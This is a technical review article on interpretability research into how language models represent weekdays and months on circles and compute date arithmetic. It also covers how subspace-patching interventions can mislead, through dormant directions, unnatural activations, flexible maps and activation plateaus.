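These figures show where the information is, but not its shape. The weekday subspaces have eight dimensions, and any arrangement of seven points fits in six, so the days need not form a circle there. A subspace can also be mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues found one that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but it held the identities of the two words. The "answer" subspace might likewise hold something other than a month.

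Feucht and colleagues also looked for circles with the same five-component probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found a circle of starting values on the day or month token throughout the layers. But they could not reliably find a circle of answers on the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared.

The missing circle is fairly weak evidence on its own, because in Mistral the circle of answers became visible only after the regression removed the effects of the starting day and the duration. Applying the same regression at layer 18 of Llama 3.1, or searching for a circle inside the answer subspace, would be a better test.

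### From August to 14 and back to February

Swaps between tasks provide much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues suspected that Llama 3.1 treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. If so, copying the contents of the subspaces from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February".

At layer 18, the swap gave the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly. Across months, weekdays and hours, it did so at least 40% of the time. The model didn't simply repeat the number from the addition prompt, except for hours, where the answers are also numbers.

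The reverse swap also worked. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14. Across the questions about months, the swap gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because questions about dates never require the model to represent hundreds.

These swaps can distinguish an ordinary sum from a position on the month circle. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they share a position on the circle. But when Feucht and colleagues copied each total into an addition prompt, the model produced different numbers, so at layer 18 it still has the full total and hasn't yet reduced it to a month.

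The swaps also help locate some of the model's mistakes. Llama 3.1 gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying from this question into a sum can produce the correct total of 30. For the month questions that the model answered incorrectly, 63% of swaps produced the right total. In those cases the mistake probably arises later, when the model converts the total to a month.

Earlier work suggested that models use some of the same components for months and numbers. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) compared circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task. On sequences of months, the circuit for continuing sequences of numerals scored 114%, the months circuit scored 80%, and a circuit for an unrelated task scored −9%.

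The case for ordinary addition is weaker for weekdays than for months. When Feucht and colleagues copied from weekday questions into sums, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When they allowed for this shift, swaps in the other direction worked reasonably well. But they chose the shift after seeing the results, and they say that they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

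### Does it get harder after December?

Feucht and colleagues also cite Llama 3.1's accuracy as evidence that it doesn't rotate around a circle. If it did, they say, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". But the model answered every question about months correctly when the month's number plus the number of months added was 12 or less, and only 55% of them when the sum was higher.

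Part of this gap comes from long durations. But even for durations of up to 12 months, the reported totals imply that the model was right only about two-thirds of the time when the answer fell after December.

The gap also depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested the same model with almost the same wording as Engels and colleagues, and took the month with the highest logit as its answer. The model got 95% of 144 questions right, making seven mistakes. Even if all seven were among the 78 questions that run past December, it got 91% of those right. Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 78 in the original experiment. The difficulty after December is therefore weak evidence against a rotation, and a much better reason to doubt one is the result of the swaps between tasks.

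### Circles of 2, 5 and 10

Numbers also have circles at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations for ordinary sums to predict Fourier features, which are the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the total and T is the period of the circle. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, unlike 7 or 12. On the first three circles, 14 is at positions 0, 4 and 4, its remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10.

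The researchers had trained the probes only on addition, but they found the same circles when the model processed questions about months, weekdays and hours. To test whether the model uses the circles, they set the position on several of them at once to match a different total. If it does, a new total of 6 should make the model answer "June" to any question about months. On average, the model's answers moved to the intended targets.

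But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, the method largely failed on "three months after January", although it worked for most targets on "seven months after January". In their plain-language account, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, they acknowledge that this makes the story "compelling, but incomplete".

The tenfold increase suggests that something else in the activation still pushes the model toward the original total. Swaps in the learned subspaces worked at natural size, so those subspaces probably contain information about the total that the fitted circles miss. Engels and colleagues didn't need an increase, but they averaged out the rest of the activation. Setting the number circles at natural size and averaging out everything else on the last token would make the two experiments easier to compare.

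For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues changed only the circles of 2, 5 and 10. Totals of 6 and 16 have the same position on all three circles, but they have to lead to different weekdays because ten days is not a whole number of weeks. The model must therefore use information beyond these circles to tell them apart.

### The 28 neurons

Each neuron in an MLP reads from the activation and adds a fixed vector back to it, scaled by how active the neuron is. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose vectors lay largely within the answer subspaces. Using a cutoff they chose by eye, they found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. These 28 included all the neurons they found for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours.

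They then silenced either these 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP. The table gives the model's accuracy for durations of up to one cycle and for ordinary sums.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

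The same few neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to correct answers in all four tasks, which is strong evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. Without these neurons, the model still gets 37% of the months right, well above guessing, so other layers probably contribute too.

The neurons fall into groups that match the circles. One neuron in the group for period 5 multiplies two readings of the activation. In questions about hours, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the duration is one more than a multiple of 5. Within each group, the neurons' output vectors add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct total on that circle. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only the two neurons for period 2, which distinguish odd totals from even ones, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers.

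The clock algorithm likewise requires multiplying a reading of the starting value by a reading of the duration. So Llama 3.1 seems to calculate with circles, in a way that resembles rotation. But it uses the circles for decimal numbers, not the circle of months.

### Fitting the two studies together

The two studies are compatible because they intervene at different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day on its own token, mostly in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the starting value and the duration are combined at around layer 18. To convert August to 8, a model must first identify the month, and it could use the circle to do so. Ordinary addition of 6 could then produce 14, and later layers could turn 14 into February and place it on a circle of answers.

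Haim and McNamee found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They shifted activations by the average difference between the activations for two months. Changing the starting month at its own token had most of its effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer at the last token had most of its effect in the final third. They shifted whole activations instead of points in a plane, so their results support the order of the stages but don't show that the models use the circles.

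Getting from the circle to a month's number would take more than a linear readout. Any direction in the plane of months gives a wave that rises and falls once a year. Odd and even months alternate six times a year, so no direction in the plane can distinguish them. If a model works only from the plane, as it must after Engels and colleagues average out the rest, some nonlinear step has to create the number. MLPs could do this, and Engels and colleagues found that the MLPs acting on the starting day and on the duration matter for the answer.

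No experiment has yet followed one model through all of these stages. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama models are close relatives, so they probably work similarly, but Mistral may well calculate dates differently. The prompts also differ between the studies. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, and they leave open how the model turns 14 into February.

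A combined experiment could directly test whether Llama 3.1 derives its numbers from the month circle. In the question "What month is six months after August?", one could move August to October's place on the circle at an early layer, then copy the answer subspace at layer 18 into an ordinary sum. If the model does derive its numbers from the circle, the result should change from 14 to 16.

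## How an intervention on a subspace can mislead

Both studies of date arithmetic found that changing the contents of a subspace changed the model's answer, and inferred that the model uses that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a change can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

### A patch along the diagonal

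Suppose one part of a model has an activation with two coordinates. The first is −1 when a text is about the morning and 1 when it is about the evening, but no later layer uses it. Negative values of the second favour the answer "morning" and positive values favour "evening", but it is 0 on every real text. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Morning texts give (−1, 0) and evening texts give (1, 0), so this part of the model contributes nothing to the answer.

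Next, we patch a morning text into an evening text along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71). The projection onto v is −0.71 for the morning text and 0.71 for the evening text, so the patch adds (−0.71 − 0.71)v = (−1, −1). This moves the evening text's activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model now leans towards "morning".

This is the intended effect, but only a slanted direction can produce it. Patching the first coordinate alone or copying the whole activation gives (−1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as (1, 0). Patching the second coordinate alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both activations. Patching along the diagonal works because it turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Makelov and colleagues prove that a 45-degree mixture gives the largest effect, so a search for the most effective direction will tend to find it.

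They also built a toy network in which this route has the same effect as a real one. The network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second to the third, so its output is x. Only the third value carries the signal. But patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the diagonal of the first two values changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third value had been patched.

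The same could happen with a circle. If x is a weekday's point in a plane instead of a single number, the corresponding diagonal plane contains a perfect ring of weekdays. Moving Monday to Thursday's place in that ring makes the network output Thursday, even though the network normally carries the day in a different plane. Averaging out the rest of the activation, as Engels and colleagues did, would not expose this problem, because the output would still be Thursday.

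Engels and colleagues have some protection from this problem because they took their planes from leading principal components or from an SAE's decoder vectors, without looking for an effect on the answer. In the toy network, PCA would never pick the diagonal (1, 1, 0), because real inputs vary only along (1, 0, 1). Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which does look for an effect on the answer.

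### The order of two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary" next. Earlier researchers had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier researchers found no significant contribution from it.

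Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to search this MLP's 3,072 hidden values for one direction that would switch the signal. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on it. They ran the same search on the model's full activation after layer 8, where they counted a direction as readable if the three main name-copying heads could read it.

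The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names. Above 100%, the incorrect name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unreadable part only | 0% | 13.9% |
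| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased that preference. Most of the effect disappeared when the direction was stripped of the part the rest of the model cannot read. A direction in the full activation worked almost as well without its unreadable part, so the search can also find genuine directions.

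Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the original's. They found a direction with an even stronger effect. The patch's success is therefore weak evidence of what this MLP learned, and probably depends more on where the MLP sits in the model. So they recommend searching in the full activation, which all later layers read from, because a signal can bypass a single MLP.

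### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a concept's natural variation will usually extend into directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction can have a large unreadable part too. Their example is the third hidden value of the toy network, which carries the signal by design. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an unreadable part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a readable part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the readable part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

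However, the 20% comes from using the readable vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, the full effect. The test still doesn't work in the toy network, because the misleading diagonal passes it too. The network has only one output, so all directions with a readable part have the same readable part once it is scaled to length 1. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 readable dimensions, so the toy network is a poor guide to how well the test works there.

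Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a patch could halve the logit difference by moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 usually prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components like this one would change GPT-2's answer.

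A more convincing criticism concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger GPT-2 model replace one fact with another, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may work only for that pair. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

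Neither side disputes the main numbers, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the 4%. They disagree about what the MLP contains. It could hold two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, and the patch would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this would fit their data but think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel so exactly in one MLP after another. They also acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values would swap the roles of the misleading and the genuine direction. Calling a direction illusory therefore depends on treating components such as MLPs as meaningful units. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

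The two views imply much the same thing about whether a model uses a structure on ordinary text. Even if the MLP contains two signals that cancel, they don't help GPT-2 choose the name, so the successful patch is not evidence that they do.

### Activations the model never produces

A dormant direction is one example of how a patch can create an activation that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods produce activations that measurably differ from natural ones: adding the average difference between two groups, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. If natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, for example, a patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from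 the centre.

Such a departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which the departure is harmful. One of its units fires only when the first two inputs add up to more than the last two. On natural inputs, the two sums are 1 and 1 for the first class, and either 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 for the second, so the unit never fires. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of the second class can make the sums 1 and 0.5. The unit then fires, which is enough on its own to change the classification.

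Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases in language models. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B that are inactive on all the test prompts but respond to unusual activations. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful patches depended on them. The models' tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" and between singular and plural verbs.

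On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, by two common measures of distance. One would expect misleading patches to be farther away. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the activation can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change often takes a larger shift.

Checking the later layers worked better. They reran each patched example while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, a misleading success scored higher on this test than a genuine one in 82% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and task. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to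 between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. Guessing would give 50%.

Liu and Chen also trained distributed alignment search on the altered models. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. Liu and Chen had made these pathways easy to trigger, so the result shows that the search will use such pathways if they exist, but not how often models contain them.

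In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5, where about 30% of successes with verbs looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction it had originally found and from the first one or four principal components. These figures could be too low, because the same check missed almost all of the planted pathways that kept neurons in range.

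The strength of a patch also matters. Liu and Chen applied directions learned from the unmodified Pythia models at up to four times their normal strength. On the pronoun task, 39% to 63% of the successes then relied mainly on planted out-of-range pathways. The date interventions in which Feucht and colleagues enlarged the number circles tenfold are therefore probably the least secure. Their subspace swaps, which worked at natural size, are more convincing.

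### A map that does the arithmetic itself

Distributed alignment search learns a rotation, which is a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with almost any algorithm.

Suppose that every prompt produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then take the activation for "Two days from Monday is" and encode "Monday" and "two" in separate coordinates. After a researcher swaps "Monday" for "Thursday", the map can convert the new coordinates into an activation that makes the model answer "Saturday". Every swap succeeds because the map, rather than the model, does the calendar arithmetic.

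The proof assumes that different inputs give different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each answer, and that the network solves the task. It also requires a countable set of inputs and an algorithm whose steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers. In practice, interchange accuracy can be high even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the map and reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models, with sentences like the one about Mary and John.

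Restricting the map to a rotation helps, because a rotation can compute much less on its own. When Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps at different stages of training, interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Linear searches can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. The subspaces it found in two versions of a model had more than 2,000 dimensions, about half of the activation space, but swapping them gave the intended answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version and 12.5% in the other.

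But linear maps can mislead too. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have partly learned the task themselves. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that those features imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with linear maps that could do more than rotate.

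Requiring a linear map might also be too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known example of such a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A linear map is enough for the weekday circle because it can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

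### What each control rules out

The most direct test for the effect in GPT-2's MLP is to split the subspace into a readable part, which affects the next layer, and an unreadable part, which doesn't. If patching the readable part alone works as well, the patch doesn't depend on the unreadable part. The split is exact for an MLP's hidden values, but Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the full activation that leaves every later component unaffected. To test a weekday plane, one would first have to identify the heads and MLPs that use the day. Failing the test is less conclusive than passing it because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a useful direction can have a large unreadable part.

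Running the same search on an untrained model tests whether the search can produce the result without anything the model has learned. If the question is about one component, randomising only that component, as Makelov and colleagues did, is more informative. For example, one could randomly redraw the weights of the layer 18 MLP in Llama 3.1 and repeat Feucht and colleagues' search after that MLP. If the search still found an "answer" subspace, high accuracy would not show that the MLP computes the answer.

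Testing on held-out examples rules out a map that has memorised its training data. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on names it had not seen in training. However, the misleading direction in GPT-2 still worked with new names and sentences, because a dormant route can work for any pair of names. Switching to a different task is therefore a harder test than changing the words. A route that happens to work for questions about months would be unlikely to turn the contents of "6+8=" into "February", which is a good reason to trust Feucht and colleagues' swaps between tasks.

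Random interventions show whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, but matching the size takes care. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares a subspace with a random one of the same dimension, and acknowledges that the random one contains a much smaller share of the activation. In Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, a random plane would contain about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so replacing that part would barely change the activation. A fairer control would move the activation the same distance in many other planes where real activations vary about as much as in the plane being tested. This control matters most when an intervention only damages a behaviour. A random disturbance might well stop a model from answering "Wednesday", but it would rarely make the model consistently answer "Saturday" when the patch should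 produce that answer.

Liu and Chen's results show that measuring a patched activation's distance from real activations is not enough to check that it looks natural. Keeping later neurons within their usual ranges can rule out routes that need extreme values, but not routes that rely on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Researchers can also penalise unnatural activity during the search. Grant and colleagues penalised patched activations that differed from natural ones with the same values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. But when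 they also prevented the search from using the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on those pathways.

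## Whether points between two weekdays mean anything

An intervention can produce an activation that no ordinary text would, particularly when researchers move a weekday around its circle. They locate the seven days by averaging over many prompts, but the positions in between come from a curve fitted through those seven points. Researchers who treat the whole curve as meaningful are making what *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) calls the continuous manifold assumption.

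A smooth curve through the seven weekdays is not evidence that the points between them mean anything, because the curve researchers usually fit can pass exactly through any seven points in any order. It is a closed cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly. If the points between Tuesday and Wednesday do mean something, some ordinary text should produce activations there, and moving an activation there should have an effect that fits an intermediate value, such as midnight or uncertainty about which of the two days it is.

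### The case for a continuous circle

In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days lay at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for values in between, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected its layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified day names. The early version lay nearer to Sunday and the late version nearer to Tuesday, as expected if the angle represents time. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave a similar result. But they didn't report how far phrases unrelated to time would shift the days, or test whether the model uses the shift.

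In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) changed Llama 3.1 8B's activations on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a spline through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one day to another. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved gradually to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they used points along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation".

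They also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers and measured how far the outputs were from it along each path. The total distance was 0.34 for the curved paths and 0.93 for the straight ones.

The order of the answers is less surprising given that the curve was built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the activations behind those averages already lead to the answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Seven unrelated directions would produce the same contrast between the curve and a straight line, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday would mix only those two days. A more informative comparison would be a path of short straight lines from each day to the next, which passes through the same averages without curving between them.

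The gradual change is weak evidence too, because layer 28 is close to the output. Suppose the odds favour Tuesday by 20 to 1 at one end of an arc and Wednesday by 20 to 1 at the other, and the logits change evenly in between. The probability of Tuesday then falls from 95% to 82%, 50%, 18% and 5% in four equal steps. A line between the activations for any two answers, such as "Paris" and "seven", could give the same smooth transition.

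Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. However, the correlation would be 1 for any order of the days if both curves used that order and each spaced the days evenly. The model's errors are more informative. When it gave some probability to wrong answers, most of that probability went to neighbouring days. This suggests that closeness on the circle is related to the model's answers, but it is evidence only about the seven days, not the points between them.

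### Plateaus

Models often respond unevenly to a gradual change in an activation. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, gradually moved that token's activation from its value in one text to its value in the other, and recorded the output of GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first, then switched quickly to the other text's output and stayed there. These flat stretches are called activation plateaus. For other pairs, the output changed fairly evenly.

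The plateaus became flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, as more layers separated the change from the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of the MLPs, but freezing attention had little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues had reported similar stable regions in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). Those regions emerge during training and are more distinct in larger models.

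If each weekday has its own plateau, then steering to a point a third of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday will have much the same effect as steering to Tuesday. Steering at layer 28 leaves too few later layers for a plateau to become visible.

### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They moved the activation on the day's name around a spline in equal steps and measured the effect at the full stop. Both the output probabilities and the layer 28 activation changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

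The experiment used neutral sentences rather than questions about dates, because date questions practically force the model to name a day. The seven weekday names had 74% of the probability after a date question and 2% after the neutral sentences. But the steps also appeared with the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues' study.

Depth may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ, because Wurgaft and colleagues steered a circle of answers on the last token, while Gupta and colleagues steered a circle of starting days on the day's own token. But depth is very likely part of the reason. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and measured the effect at every layer from 3 to 31, the contrast between the days and the arcs grew stronger in later layers.

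They also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the layer 28 activation changes with each entry of the layer 2 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity across all directions. They calculated the norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre. It had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, and these low-sensitivity areas extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

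The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them. An even ring would give 1 everywhere.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

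In Llama, the norm has clear but shallow minima, and most of the contrast is in the direction along the ring. In GPT-2 XL, the contrast appears only in that direction.

### Do the seven names cause the steps?

English has seven names for the days, so the steps might come from those names in the output rather than from how the model represents the day. The logits of the names changed a good deal during steering, even though their probabilities were tiny. Gupta and colleagues set the logits of 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space before it) to minus infinity, which removes them from the output probabilities. The overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

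They then looked at the rest of the vocabulary. Random sets of 14 tokens showed a weaker version of the same sevenfold pattern, and the tokens that showed it most strongly were unrelated to weekdays. The unembedding vectors of those tokens were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens, so interference from the weekday names probably doesn't explain the pattern.

These controls deal with the names in the output, but the input also has only seven names. At layer 2, the activation on "Monday" is probably still mostly the word's fixed embedding, so a continuous range of days there would be surprising. The experiments that look for in-between values in later layers are therefore more important.

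### Clock times

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation on the day's name. The first principal component almost entirely reflected the hour, and the weekdays formed a ring in the second and third components. The model represents the time of day at this token, but mostly outside the plane of the ring, which contained only 0.2% of the variation among the average activations for each hour.

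A small part of the variation lay in the plane and followed the pattern Engels and colleagues had found, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the average gap of 51 degrees represents a full day, the largest shift is about three hours. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" moved the days by similar amounts, so the shifts may have nothing to do with time.

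To test whether the model uses the shift, Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted. They then moved the day's activation up to halfway along the ring towards the next or previous day. If the arcs represented time continuously, this should change the average by about twelve hours, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute) at every layer they tested from 2 to 28.

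They also moved the activation by the same amount along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, after removing the part of that difference that lay along the ring. This made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction, while an equally large random change had almost no effect. A change in the time of day was therefore detectable with these prompts, which makes the lack of effect from moving along the ring much more convincing. These experiments were on Llama, so the shifts Engels and colleagues found in Mistral may still have more of an effect.

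### Being unsure of the day

A point between two days could instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. They projected the layer 28 activation at the full stop onto the weekday plane.

As the sentences became more evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke, the line from the centre to that day. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same pattern.

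The activations formed two clusters, one near Monday's spoke and one near Wednesday's. If the model simply averaged the points for Monday and Wednesday on a flat circle, the result would point exactly at Tuesday, at 62% of the radius. Gupta and colleagues analysed the clusters separately because the mean of both would have fallen between them and wrongly suggested a continuous path.

The clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, so the result is least certain for the arcs between them. The distance from the centre does seem to vary with the model's confidence, which would make that distance a meaningful continuous quantity in the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether changing the distance changes the model's confidence.

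### Ordinary text

Besides time or uncertainty, the arcs might represent something nobody has thought of. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the weekday plane and projected the rest onto it.

At first the arcs looked well filled. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, giving seven texts with the same context. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one.

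The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven separate clusters. Context had mostly moved all seven days in the same direction. The subtraction would not have removed a rotation around the ring, because rotating seven evenly spaced points about their centre doesn't change their average. So if the preceding text often rotated a day towards its neighbour, this method should have shown it.

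Llama reads from left to right, so in "Tuesday evening" the word "evening" can't affect the activation on "Tuesday". On later tokens, the researchers found that the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size and the day was much harder to decode. The same ring is therefore unlikely to represent "Tuesday evening" as a point closer to Wednesday, but the model could combine the two words in some other plane.

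### What low sensitivity can show

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. They don't conclude that the circle is spurious, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that occur in real text.

One possible cause is error correction. A model that stores many features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so it should respond more to changes along real features than to other changes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested six models and found that a change along an even mixture of two concept directions had to be larger than a change along either direction alone to have the same effect. The paper's typical estimates imply a difference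 of only about 5% for two equally sensitive directions, but random directions showed essentially none.

The evidence on whether plateaus mark natural activations is mixed. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations lack the plateaus that real ones have. But Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that sensitivity at a single point did not distinguish real activations from artificial ones. The difference appeared on the path between two activations, which crossed a barrier of high sensitivity when both were real but generally did not when both were artificial.

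The high sensitivity between weekdays is therefore better evidence of separate states than the low sensitivity at each day. But Finlayson and colleagues found the same barriers of high sensitivity between activations from randomly chosen text, so a barrier between Tuesday and Wednesday may not be specific to weekdays. They also expect the pattern to be more complicated for very similar activations, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

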